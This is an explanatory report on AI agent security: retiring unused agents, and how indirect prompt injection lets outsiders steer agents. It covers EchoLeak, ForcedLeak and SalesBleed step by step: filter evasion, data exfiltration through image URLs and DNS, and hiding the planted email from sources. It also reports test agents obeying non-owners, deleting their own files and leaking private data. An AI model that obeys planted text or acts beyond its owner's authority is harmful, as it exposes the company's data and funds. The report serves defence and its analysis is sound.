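Suspending an agent before deleting it answers much of the objection, because an administrator can reverse a suspension in minutes if somebody complains. Microsoft suggests disabling agents to retire them gradually. The administrator has to watch for problems through the agent's full cycle, because two quiet weeks in February don't show whether anyone needs an agent that runs on 1 April. A suspension can still cause a missed deadline, so the administrator should warn the owner first.

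A policy that retires agents for inactivity can disable ones that are still needed but rarely run. According to EntraDiff, a Microsoft policy now in preview notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455. An agent that runs on the first day of each quarter goes 90 to 92 days between runs, so the policy could disable it just before its next run unless someone acts on the warning a month earlier. The policy would also disable an agent that runs once a year, but people would notice the missed run about 90 days before the agent was deleted.

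Tying expiry to a project or purpose avoids most of this trouble. The tax agent's work is still listed as active, so its credentials renew however rarely it runs. The invoice agent loses its access when the migration closes, even if it ran the night before. This depends on people keeping the project register accurate. A forgotten project can stay open for years, so each register entry also needs an end date. *Control 2.26*, part of a published catalogue of controls for Entra agents, sets a maximum term for access and requires a person to approve each renewal and document the business reason. The approver can still approve renewals without checking them, but at least has to give a reason, and "supplier migration" would look odd three months after the migration ended.

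### What identity platforms offer

Several identity platforms now have the settings needed for the first steps of the procedure, but they differ on whether an agent must have an owner. Microsoft requires a sponsor, the person or group who decides whether the agent is still needed, and makes a technical owner optional. A sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on, so a sponsor who suspends the tax agent by mistake may need to find an administrator quickly. JumpCloud's *Get Started* requires an owner, while Okta's *Add AI agents manually* makes owners optional but recommends at least two.

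When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra automatically transfers the role to the sponsor's manager. This keeps someone responsible for the agent, but the manager may not know what it does. The transfer also wouldn't help with the invoice agent at first, because the analyst changed jobs without leaving the company. Entra can email the manager about such a move if an administrator has set up the workflow.

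Entra can also put an end date on an agent's access. According to Microsoft, an administrator can assign bundles of permissions, called access packages, for a fixed period. The sponsor gets a notice as the end date approaches and can request an extension, which may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. This is a sensible default for a forgotten agent, since a busy former owner is likely to ignore the notice.

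Some newer products issue credentials for a single run. WorkOS's *Agent Auth*, which entered early access in September 2026, gives an agent short-lived tokens with narrow permissions each time it runs. An O'Reilly article argues for a similar approach, in which credentials expire when their task ends, but describes the industry's work on it as early-stage. The software that issues the tokens must still be notified when the project closes, or it will keep issuing new ones to an agent that runs every night.

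These controls apply only to agents that a company has registered with the platform. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities altogether can push teams towards older kinds of accounts that are harder to see. Rules that make registration slow or renewal tedious could have a similar effect. An analyst in a hurry can still bypass registration by pasting in an API key.

### How many companies have a policy

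The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 383 IT and security professionals in August and September 2025, and 78% said their organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. Oasis Security, which sells software for managing such identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

The finding covers more than agents, because most respondents counted service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots as AI identities, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026). Some of the 78% may also have had informal habits that work well enough in a small company. Still, the Alliance's later survey on agents found a similar result, with only 21% having a formal process for decommissioning them.

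Few organisations had automated the work either. In the Oasis survey, 14% said they created and removed AI identities automatically, 41% used a mixture of automatic and manual steps, and 27% did everything by hand. More than 16% didn't track the creation of AI identities at all. Those organisations would struggle to retire an agent even with a good written policy, because nobody would know it existed.

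## How agents come to obey instructions from the wrong source

A good retirement procedure doesn't protect the invoice agent on day 20, when the migration is still open and the agent's credentials are supposed to work. If an outsider emails an invoice containing an instruction, the agent may carry it out using the company's key. A colleague with no right to edit supplier records might get the agent to change them just by asking. Both problems arise from how language models read text.

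### Commands and data in one stream

Older software had a similar weakness. Some websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a form straight into a database command, so a visitor could type extra commands and the database would run them. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands, and they largely know how to prevent it. The website sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, and the database never runs the text as a command.

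A language model receives instructions and data together as one string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes each new token from all the tokens before it. The role labels are also tokens in that string. Training teaches the model to give more weight to text under some labels, but this learned tendency can fail on wording that the training didn't cover.

An agent trained to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would be much less useful. A clerk who asks an agent to deal with an invoice wants it to act on a line giving the supplier's new address. A programmer who asks a coding agent to install some software expects it to follow the installation guide. Whether the agent should act on a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the agent often can't tell either from the wording.

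In direct prompt injection, an attacker types instructions into a chatbot. Outsiders usually can't log in to a company's internal agents, so the greater worry for a business is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves instructions in material the agent will read later.

### One attack from start to finish

Suppose the invoice agent also posts a summary of each night's changes on an internal web page for the accounts department. An attacker wants the company's list of suppliers and their bank details.

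The attacker emails the shared mailbox an invoice that contains an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a company account or a stolen password. Nothing happens until the scheduled nightly run, when the harness searches the mailbox and adds the new invoices to the context. The planted instruction is then in the same sequence as the analyst's saved prompt.

If the model obeys, it generates a request to read all the supplier records. The harness runs the request with the agent's key, and the purchasing system returns the records because the key is valid. The agent will probably also do its usual work, so the run looks normal.

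The invoice agent has no tool for sending email, but it can get the data out of the company by putting a picture in its summary. When someone in accounts opens the page, the browser fetches the picture from whatever web address the model wrote, without anyone clicking on anything. That address can contain the supplier list, just as the address of a search results page contains the search terms. The attacker's server records the list when it receives the request for the picture.

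An attacker who wants to change a record doesn't need to get any data out, because the damage is done once the tool call succeeds. Stealing data is harder. In EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, the two best-documented cases, researchers had to work harder to get the data out than to make the model obey.

### Where planted text gets in

Any text that the harness adds to the context can carry an instruction, including some that people rarely think of as reading material.

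| Entry point | Who can write there | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | When a run or a question retrieves the message |
| Shared documents | Anyone who can edit or upload them | When a search returns them |
| Web forms | Any visitor to the website | When someone processes the record |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever maintains the tool | When the harness loads the tool |
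| Code repositories | Contributors, who may be strangers | When the agent works on the code |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text reached an earlier run | In later runs, until someone deletes it |

Tool descriptions are short texts that describe each tool's purpose to the model. Users rarely see them, but the model receives them along with the user's request. PYMNTS's *Banks Are Racing Into AI Faster Than Security Can Follow* summarises a Microsoft scenario similar to the invoice agent. Someone secretly alters the description of a tool for vendor invoices. The agent then uses an analyst's permissions to collect invoice files and sends them to an outside server, while giving the analyst a normal-looking answer. The scenario is hypothetical, but the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated the technique in 2025.

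In a code repository, the instructions can be in a comment or in the project's introductory file. Goel describes a coding agent that reads such a file, runs the commands the file suggests as part of its analysis, and passes along whatever passwords are available where it runs. Goel's GPT-5.1 agent acted unsafely in nine of ten test runs with instructions planted in repository files and no defences. Goel built a minimal agent for the test, so the result is weak evidence of how often commercial products fail.

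An attacker who plants text in shared documents may want to corrupt the agent's answers more than to command it. Dehghantanha cites research in which a few planted documents were enough to steer a system's answers on a chosen subject. The planted text stays in the search index after the conversation ends, so it can affect a different user's answers weeks later.

An attack can also outlast the conversation in which it began if the agent saves the attacker's instructions to memory. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's write-up of a conference talk, describes a chain of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants that let an attacker steal data and plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. Microsoft has since patched the flaws. If a company deletes a malicious email but keeps the agent's notes, the agent could still read the email's instructions on its next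 run.

### EchoLeak: an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. Only people inside the company can use it, but anyone can send them email. In January 2025 the research team Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak company data. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

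*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is an account of the vulnerability by its discoverers at Aim. Microsoft already had a filter meant to catch prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim got past it by writing the instructions as if they were for the employee who received the email, without mentioning AI or Copilot. A filter strict enough to stop that email might also stop much ordinary office mail, which is full of requests to the reader.

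Copilot then had to find the email. Retrieval systems commonly split long texts into pieces and search each piece separately, though Aim did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked. Aim sent one long email with sections on common office subjects, such as onboarding new staff and taking leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. If an employee asked about any of these subjects, Copilot could pull part of the email into its context.

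The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the address of an image. Microsoft had two defences against this. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The browser also had a Content Security Policy, which let it load images only from a list of approved servers. Aim found that a Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch an outside address on request, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. Aim also instructed the model never to mention the email, which kept the email out of the sources that Copilot lists for the user.

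Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open a file or follow a link. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email. The leak was limited to what was already in the model's context, such as the chat history and the documents fetched for that conversation. An attacker could have taken very sensitive material, depending largely on what the employee was working on.

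EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Outsiders can't check Microsoft's records, but Aim knew of no victims either, and it had good reason to publicise one because it sold protection against such attacks.

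Ravia argues that the term "prompt injection" is too vague to help much in designing a defence, and proposes "LLM scope violation" for the specific fault, in which text from outside the company made the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, proposes separating external text from internal text within the prompt, along with better filters and tighter limits on output.

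### ForcedLeak: a web form and an expired domain

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work on customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce have Web-to-Lead, which stores what a visitor types into a form on the company's website as a lead, the record of a possible customer. On 28 July 2025 the security firm Noma told Salesforce that a stranger could use the form to steal data through an agent.

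*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a forum copy of Noma's account, describes how the researchers did it. They first asked an Agentforce agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "orange", so they knew the agent would handle requests unrelated to customer records. Then they looked for a field on the form long enough to hold instructions. The name, company and email fields hold 40 or 80 characters, but the description field holds 42,000.

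Next, an employee had to give the agent an ordinary sales request. In the demonstration, the employee asked it to check a lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. This request directed the agent to act on text that a stranger had written. The researchers had filled the description with a short list of questions. Some were harmless, but one was about the email addresses of the company's other leads, and the last item called for an image whose web address contained the answer.

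Salesforce, like Microsoft, had a list of servers from which the browser could load images. According to both The Hacker News (2025) and Noma's account, one domain on the list had expired and was for sale. Noma bought it for $5. Without that domain, the agent would still have followed the planted instructions, but the browser would have blocked the image request and the data would not have leaked.

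The expired domain was a leftover permission, like SpyCloud's Drift token. Salesforce's software still trusted the domain after its registration lapsed, just as SpyCloud's database still accepted the token after the contract ended. Here the leftover permission gave no access to data by itself, and it became dangerous only in combination with an agent that followed a stranger's instructions. A company that lists an agent's credentials and triggers before retiring it could reasonably also list the domains that its systems trust, and check periodically that it still owns them.

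Salesforce recovered the domain and began restricting Agentforce agents to an approved list of web addresses. Its alert described the list as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The fix therefore left agents able to obey planted text but tried to stop them from sending data to unapproved addresses. Noma also advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious entries, because an instruction planted before the fix could remain in the database until an employee asked about that lead.

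ForcedLeak was also a demonstration. The harm Noma describes, including the loss of sales plans and customer contacts, is what could happen if somebody exploited the flaw.

### Cases from 2026

Salesforce's approved list held for about a year, until researchers at Zenity Labs reported a new attack through the same web form in June 2026, which they named SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) explains that the planted text made the agent look up company names and deal sizes, then send them past the list through DNS, the internet's system for finding the server behind a name. A lookup can carry data because the name may contain any text and the request reaches a server run by the domain's owner. Salesforce fixed the flaw on 18 August. The researchers asked only for names and deal sizes, but noted that the same route could reach anything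 the agent's search tool could, which typically includes accounts and contacts.

According to Zenity, any agent is vulnerable to this kind of theft if it reads records that outsiders submit, displays links or images to users, and has access to sensitive data. Many business agents have all three features, and most of those need them to do their work.

Between the two discoveries, another firm, Capsule Security, showed that text planted in SharePoint forms could redirect agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and that public lead forms could be used the same way against Agentforce agents, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) rates the Copilot Studio flaw, known as ShareLeak, 7.5 out of 10 and reports that an attacker can view sensitive information without logging in. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520*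 (2026) gives Microsoft's exploit status as "Not Exploited", so ShareLeak also appears to have been found by researchers rather than used to steal data.

Copilot has had further problems. SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis describes in a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, let an attacker take emails and security codes after the victim clicked one ordinary-looking link. The link's address contained text that Copilot's search feature treated as a prompt. This is a problem for defences that label outside documents as untrusted, because the text arrived through the same box as the employee's own requests. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. Then on 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, which now belongs to Cato Networks, announced three new zero-click attacks that start with an email and steal Copilot data. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a follow-up to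 EchoLeak a year on. Microsoft's original patch for EchoLeak evidently closed one route but left the underlying weakness.

A bank transfer can also carry an instruction. Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI agents, tested the assistant in the app of a European bank it did not name. The testers sent one or two cents to a customer's account and put instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a fake request to log in again. Such a message would be unusually convincing because it appears inside the bank's app and can mention real transactions.

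No customer lost money, because this was a controlled test and the bank fixed the flaw. The test showed only that the assistant could be made to mislead the person reading its answer, not that it could be made to transfer funds. The bank already had filters, but they failed for much the same reason as Microsoft's. The text looked harmless by itself and took effect only once it was in the assistant's context.

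Somebody did lose money in May 2026, when an attacker used a Morse code message on the social network X to trick two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency, from a linked wallet. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value at $150,000 to $200,000. The entry is an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident database, so its details deserve some caution. The setup was also unusual, since few companies connect a wallet to an agent that takes messages from the public. But as with the invoice agent, an outsider supplied text that the agent had the authority to act on. A filter that looks for suspicious English phrases would probably have missed the Morse code.

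There are therefore many demonstrations but very few thefts. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to report agent security incidents, also finds an extensive academic literature but relatively few documented incidents in actual use. It cites studies showing that attackers prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen credentials, but those studies date from 2023 and 2024, before most companies had agents worth attacking. The Drift thefts fit this explanation, since the intruder stole tokens and did not need to manipulate the chat agent. Some injections may also have succeeded unnoticed, because a company can recognise one afterwards only if it has kept the text that the model read.

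### Requests from colleagues

All the attacks above depend on text from outsiders. A colleague can misuse an agent without planting anything, just by using it as intended.

The sales colleague who writes to the invoice agent is one case. Another is the kind of agent Goel describes, which serves a whole company and has wider access than most of its staff. A software developer may ask such an agent for a file without realising that they aren't allowed to see it. The agent's wider access also makes every employee's account more valuable to a thief. A thief who takes over a junior developer's account can ask the agent for material the developer could never have opened, then have the agent summarise it and send it out.

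Search can have the same effect without anyone asking for a particular file. Dehghantanha warns that if a retrieval system doesn't check document permissions, it can return passages that the user has no right to see. Suppose the accounts department loads its whole shared drive into a search index for an agent. The drive may have restricted the salary file to two people, but the index holds a copy of the text without that restriction. A question about staffing costs could then bring up individual salaries, even though neither the person asking nor the agent's builder did anything that looks like an attack.

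### The confused deputy

Computer scientists named this problem the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

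Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. A deputy is a program that acts for others and has its own authority, and it becomes confused when it uses that authority for someone who lacks it. The compiler worked as written, and the operating system correctly determined that it had permission to write to the folder. Nothing in the system recorded that this permission was for keeping statistics or that the request to write to the billing file came from a customer.

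Agents repeat the pattern with looser instructions. Ravia describes the confused deputy problem without using the term, comparing EchoLeak to a low-privilege program that accesses protected files through a program with higher privileges.

| Case | Who makes the request | What that person may do directly | Authority borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy's compiler | A customer | Run the compiler | The compiler's right to write in the system folder |
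| The invoice agent | A colleague in sales | Email the shared mailbox | The key for supplier records |
| EchoLeak | An outside sender | Send an email | The employee's access to company files |
| ForcedLeak | A website visitor | Fill in a form | The agent's access to customer records |

Goel suggests limiting the agent's token to the requesting user's rights. This stops the sales colleague because the purchasing system then rejects the change even if the agent attempts it.

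Checking the user's rights does much less against planted text. Copilot was searching the employee's mailbox and files on the employee's behalf, so the check would have found nothing wrong. The outsider used the employee's rights by getting a sentence into the context. To refuse, the system would have needed to trace the request back to the email and apply the rights of its sender, who had none. The harness generally can't do this because it has no dependable record of which sentence in the context led the model to make a tool call.

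Compilers are also easier to repair than agents. A programmer can permanently fix the fault by changing the compiler to write a customer's output only where that customer has permission. An agent, however, takes requests in ordinary language and may have to identify the sender by the name at the top of a message.

### Tests in which agents obeyed strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February 2026, Natalie Shapira and colleagues looked at how agents handle instructions from the wrong source. They gave agents in a live laboratory environment email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some as ordinary users and others trying to cause trouble. The paper describes eleven cases.

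In several cases, agents did what people other than their owners asked, including running commands and handing over private information. One agent refused when a researcher asked for a Social Security number contained in an email, but when the researcher asked it to forward the whole email, it did so without removing the number. The agent had apparently treated the number as sensitive without considering whether the researcher should be reading its owner's mail.

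Another researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent detected that the account was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name, where the agent accepted the researcher as its owner and followed instructions to delete its own files and change who had administrator access.

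The researchers chose the eleven cases in this exploratory study to illustrate failures, so the cases can't show how often an agent in a business would obey a stranger. The display-name case points to a weakness that a company can fix. The agent had to work out its owner's identity from the conversation, and in a new channel it had only the display name to go on. Discord gives every account an identifier that users can't change, and software outside the model could have compared that identifier with the owner's before passing on any request to delete files.

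## How well defences against planted instructions work

A fixed account identifier can show whether a request came from an agent's owner, but it doesn't help with an instruction planted in an invoice, which the agent has to read no matter who sent it. Developers mainly deal with planted text by training the model to ignore it, filtering what the model reads and writes, and designing the system so that an agent that obeys planted instructions can do little damage.

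### Training the model

Developers train a model to resist prompt injection by giving it practice tasks in which some of the text it reads contains planted instructions, and rewarding it for finishing the user's task while ignoring them. People can't write enough different attacks, so OpenAI generates them with an automated attacker, GPT-Red.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's automated test of indirect injection, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But OpenAI trained and tested Astra with the same kind of attacker, so part of the gain may be specific to that kind of attacker.

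In another test, OpenAI gave the models a browsing task but no internet connection. They could reach only a simulated message board, which OpenAI had filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% rate is weak evidence of how often Sol would do it in an office.

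According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), neither training nor defensive prompts offer a formal guarantee, and both remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

Defensive prompts take less work to add than defences that change the model. One technique, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text. Microsoft found that marking data makes injection harder, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The developer of the invoice agent could add such marks in an afternoon, and probably should, but an attacker can still look for wording that works despite them.

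### Filters

A filter is separate software, often a smaller model, that checks text before the agent reads it or checks the agent's output before it takes effect. In EchoLeak, the filter missed an email that read like ordinary office mail. David C warns especially against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises buyers to be wary of any product whose seller promises to "stop" prompt injection.

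A stricter filter catches more attacks but also holds back more legitimate mail. Suppose the invoice mailbox receives 10,000 messages a month, five of them malicious, and a filter catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate messages. Each month, the filter would hold about 100 legitimate messages and four or five attacks. Staff would soon get used to releasing whatever it held. The filter would also miss about one attack every two months.

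Filters on output work the same way however the attacker words the instruction. A list of approved web addresses, for example, blocks leaks to unknown servers. But the list has to cover every route by which data can leave, and Salesforce's list failed once researchers found that data could leave through DNS lookups.

When Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, operated a computer through its screen, attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them, VentureBeat reports. That is a useful reduction, but a company could hardly rely on the safeguards alone.

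### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The best-known design for limiting a deceived agent is CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on an earlier proposal by the software developer Simon Willison to use two models, one that plans and acts and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, describes its parts. Applied to the invoice agent, they would work like this:

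1. The analyst's request to correct postal addresses goes to a planning model that never sees an invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program searches the mailbox, takes the address from each invoice, finds the supplier's record and updates the address if the two differ.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
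3. When the program needs something from an invoice, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, the quarantined one. This model has no tools and can only return the value that the program asked for, in this case an address.
4. The interpreter labels every value. One label, Sources, records where the value came from. Another, Readers, records who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that a programmer wrote in advance. The policy examines the requested action, the values and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

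If an invoice contains an instruction to export every supplier's bank details, it may mislead the quarantined model, but the program has no export step and the model can't add one. At worst, the model returns a wrong address. If the program also posted the nightly summary, and the summary included an image with bank details in its URL, a policy could block the post because the outside server that would receive those details isn't permitted to read them.

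The wrong address is still a problem, and *CaMeLoT* notes that separating the models may not stop an attacker from changing the data that goes into a correctly chosen tool call. The danger is greater if the analyst has also asked the agent to correct bank details. An attacker could then send an invoice with a false account number and no instruction, which is ordinary invoice fraud. The labels allow a rule against this, such as one that blocks saving an account number from an outside email until a person approves it. But someone has to think of the rule and write it, because the interpreter enforces only the policies it has.

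The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%, so the protection reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in the benchmark. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was also much more secure than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and tool filtering, which removes the tools that a task doesn't need.

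CaMeL works poorly for tasks in which the next step depends on what a document says. If a manager emails a list of chores and the user tells the agent to do them, the planning model can't write the program without reading the email. CaMeL therefore suits an agent that compares addresses every night but would be a poor fit for an executive's general assistant.

A refusal halfway through a run can also leave some supplier records updated and others not. *CaMeLoT* proposes verifying the plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies CaMeL to groups of agents. In its example, planted text reaches both a database agent and a coordinating agent, and each treats it as untrusted data that can't alter its plan. The procurement agent that calls the invoice agent would need the same protection.

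CaMeL also does not protect the person who reads the answer. A quarantined model could still produce a fake login request like the one in Blue41's test, and the program would show it to the customer as part of the answer.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few companies will rebuild an agent around CaMeL, but anyone can check which abilities an agent combines. In June 2025 Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who can plant text where an agent with all three will read it may be able to make the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents that attack. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both involved all three, and the conditions that Zenity listed after SalesBleed are nearly the same.

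The invoice agent also has the full trifecta, though its builder might not notice, because data can leave through a picture in the agent's nightly summary. If the company blocks outside pictures, the supplier list can't leave that way. A planted instruction could still make the agent change a supplier's bank details, because the trifecta is about data theft and this attack doesn't steal data.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, also covers such changes. It names three properties and requires a person to supervise any agent that has all three in one session, as the invoice agent does.

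| Property | In the invoice agent | How the company could remove it | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes untrustworthy input | Reads email from anyone | Take invoices only through a portal where suppliers log in | Invoices from suppliers who use only email |
| Has access to sensitive systems or private data | Can read supplier records and bank details | Give it a separate list of names and postal addresses | Any check on bank details |
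| Changes data or communicates externally | Edits records and posts a summary | Have it propose changes for a person to enter | Corrections made overnight |

The last row is probably the best choice here, because the migration lasts 60 days and the accounts department already employs people who know the suppliers. A person entering the changes might also notice an odd account number, if the list is short enough to read properly.

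An agent limited to two properties can still do harm. Willison objected that an agent which reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without private data. If the company gave the invoice agent only names and addresses, an outsider could still get it to replace an address with a false one, and a cheque or tax form might then go to the wrong place.

Applying the rule to each session separately can also miss a risk. An agent might read outside email on Monday and save notes, then edit records on Tuesday without opening the mailbox. Each session seems to stay within the rule, but if Tuesday's session loads Monday's notes, it may also load text written by an outsider. The company would have to treat the notes as untrusted input.

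A simpler and stricter rule came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C quotes. Under it, when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After opening a stranger's invoice, the agent could do only what the stranger could do, which doesn't include editing supplier records. The harness wouldn't need to work out which sentence led to a tool call. But the rule would also stop the invoice agent from working unattended, since its job is to change records after reading strangers' mail.

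### Why the number of attempts matters

An attack success rate is the share of attempted injections that make an agent do what the attacker wanted. Even a 1% rate matters, because an outsider can send as many emails as they like. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
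|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Real attempts are not independent. An agent that ignores an email once will probably ignore an exact copy, so sending a hundred copies helps an attacker far less than a hundred independent attempts would. Averages also hide differences between tasks. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time on half of a company's agents and never on the others. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each agent, the attacker would have broken into about 43% of them, rather than the 63% expected if every agent had a 1% rate. More attempts could never raise that share above 50%.

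The Opus 4.6 figures follow this pattern. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on the agent operating a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200. Some of the test scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from each failure does better than one who repeats the same attempt. How much the attacker can learn depends on the target. An attacker with an account on the same commercial assistant as the victim can practise on it before sending a single polished email. An attacker who targets the invoice agent would learn slowly, because they don't know its saved prompt and hear nothing back when an email fails.

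### Attack success rates in 2026

In 2025, researchers tested published defences against attackers who could adapt to each one, and most of the defences failed. Since then, developers have trained models against automated attackers, and some now report results for repeated attack attempts. Scores have also improved, but the figures below come from different tests and can't be used to rank the companies.

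| System and test | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated test | Average for a single query | Automated attacker similar to the one used in training | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 per scenario | No, the attacks predate the model's release | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 15 per scenario | Attacks from the same fixed set | 27.0% | OpenAI |
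| Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | Yes | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Yes | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Code in Auto Mode, commissioned test | 10 per scenario | No, 72 set scenarios | 0.00% | Heaton |
| Claude Code in Auto Mode, researcher's test | Small sample | Yes, an attack aimed at this product | About 60–80% | Heaton |

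Gray Swan, which develops tools for attacking AI systems, supplied 1,810 attacks from contests held earlier in 2026. The attacks cover coding, tool use and operating a computer, and are meant to cause harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments. Astra's 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the behaviours the attackers wanted. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt would produce this figure. So most of the gap between OpenAI's 0.21% and Gray Swan's 8.5% comes from the number of attempts.

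The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% is good evidence of progress, because both models were tested on the same benchmark. The result doesn't show how Astra would do against people who had spent a month studying it.

The Fable 5 figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's system card. Opus 4.8, an earlier model, scored 2.09% on the same measure. A figure like 0.41% is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. It could be the share of scenarios that attackers broke at any point in 200 attempts, which would make the agent very robust. But if it is the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

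Anthropic's later models seem to have kept or extended these gains. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model to that date on an external injection benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the 0.41% figure is for a model two versions old.

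*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Its attacks are modelled on ones PromptArmor's researchers have found in real products. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but if the claim is right, Gemini's perfect record on other benchmarks did not hold on a harder one.

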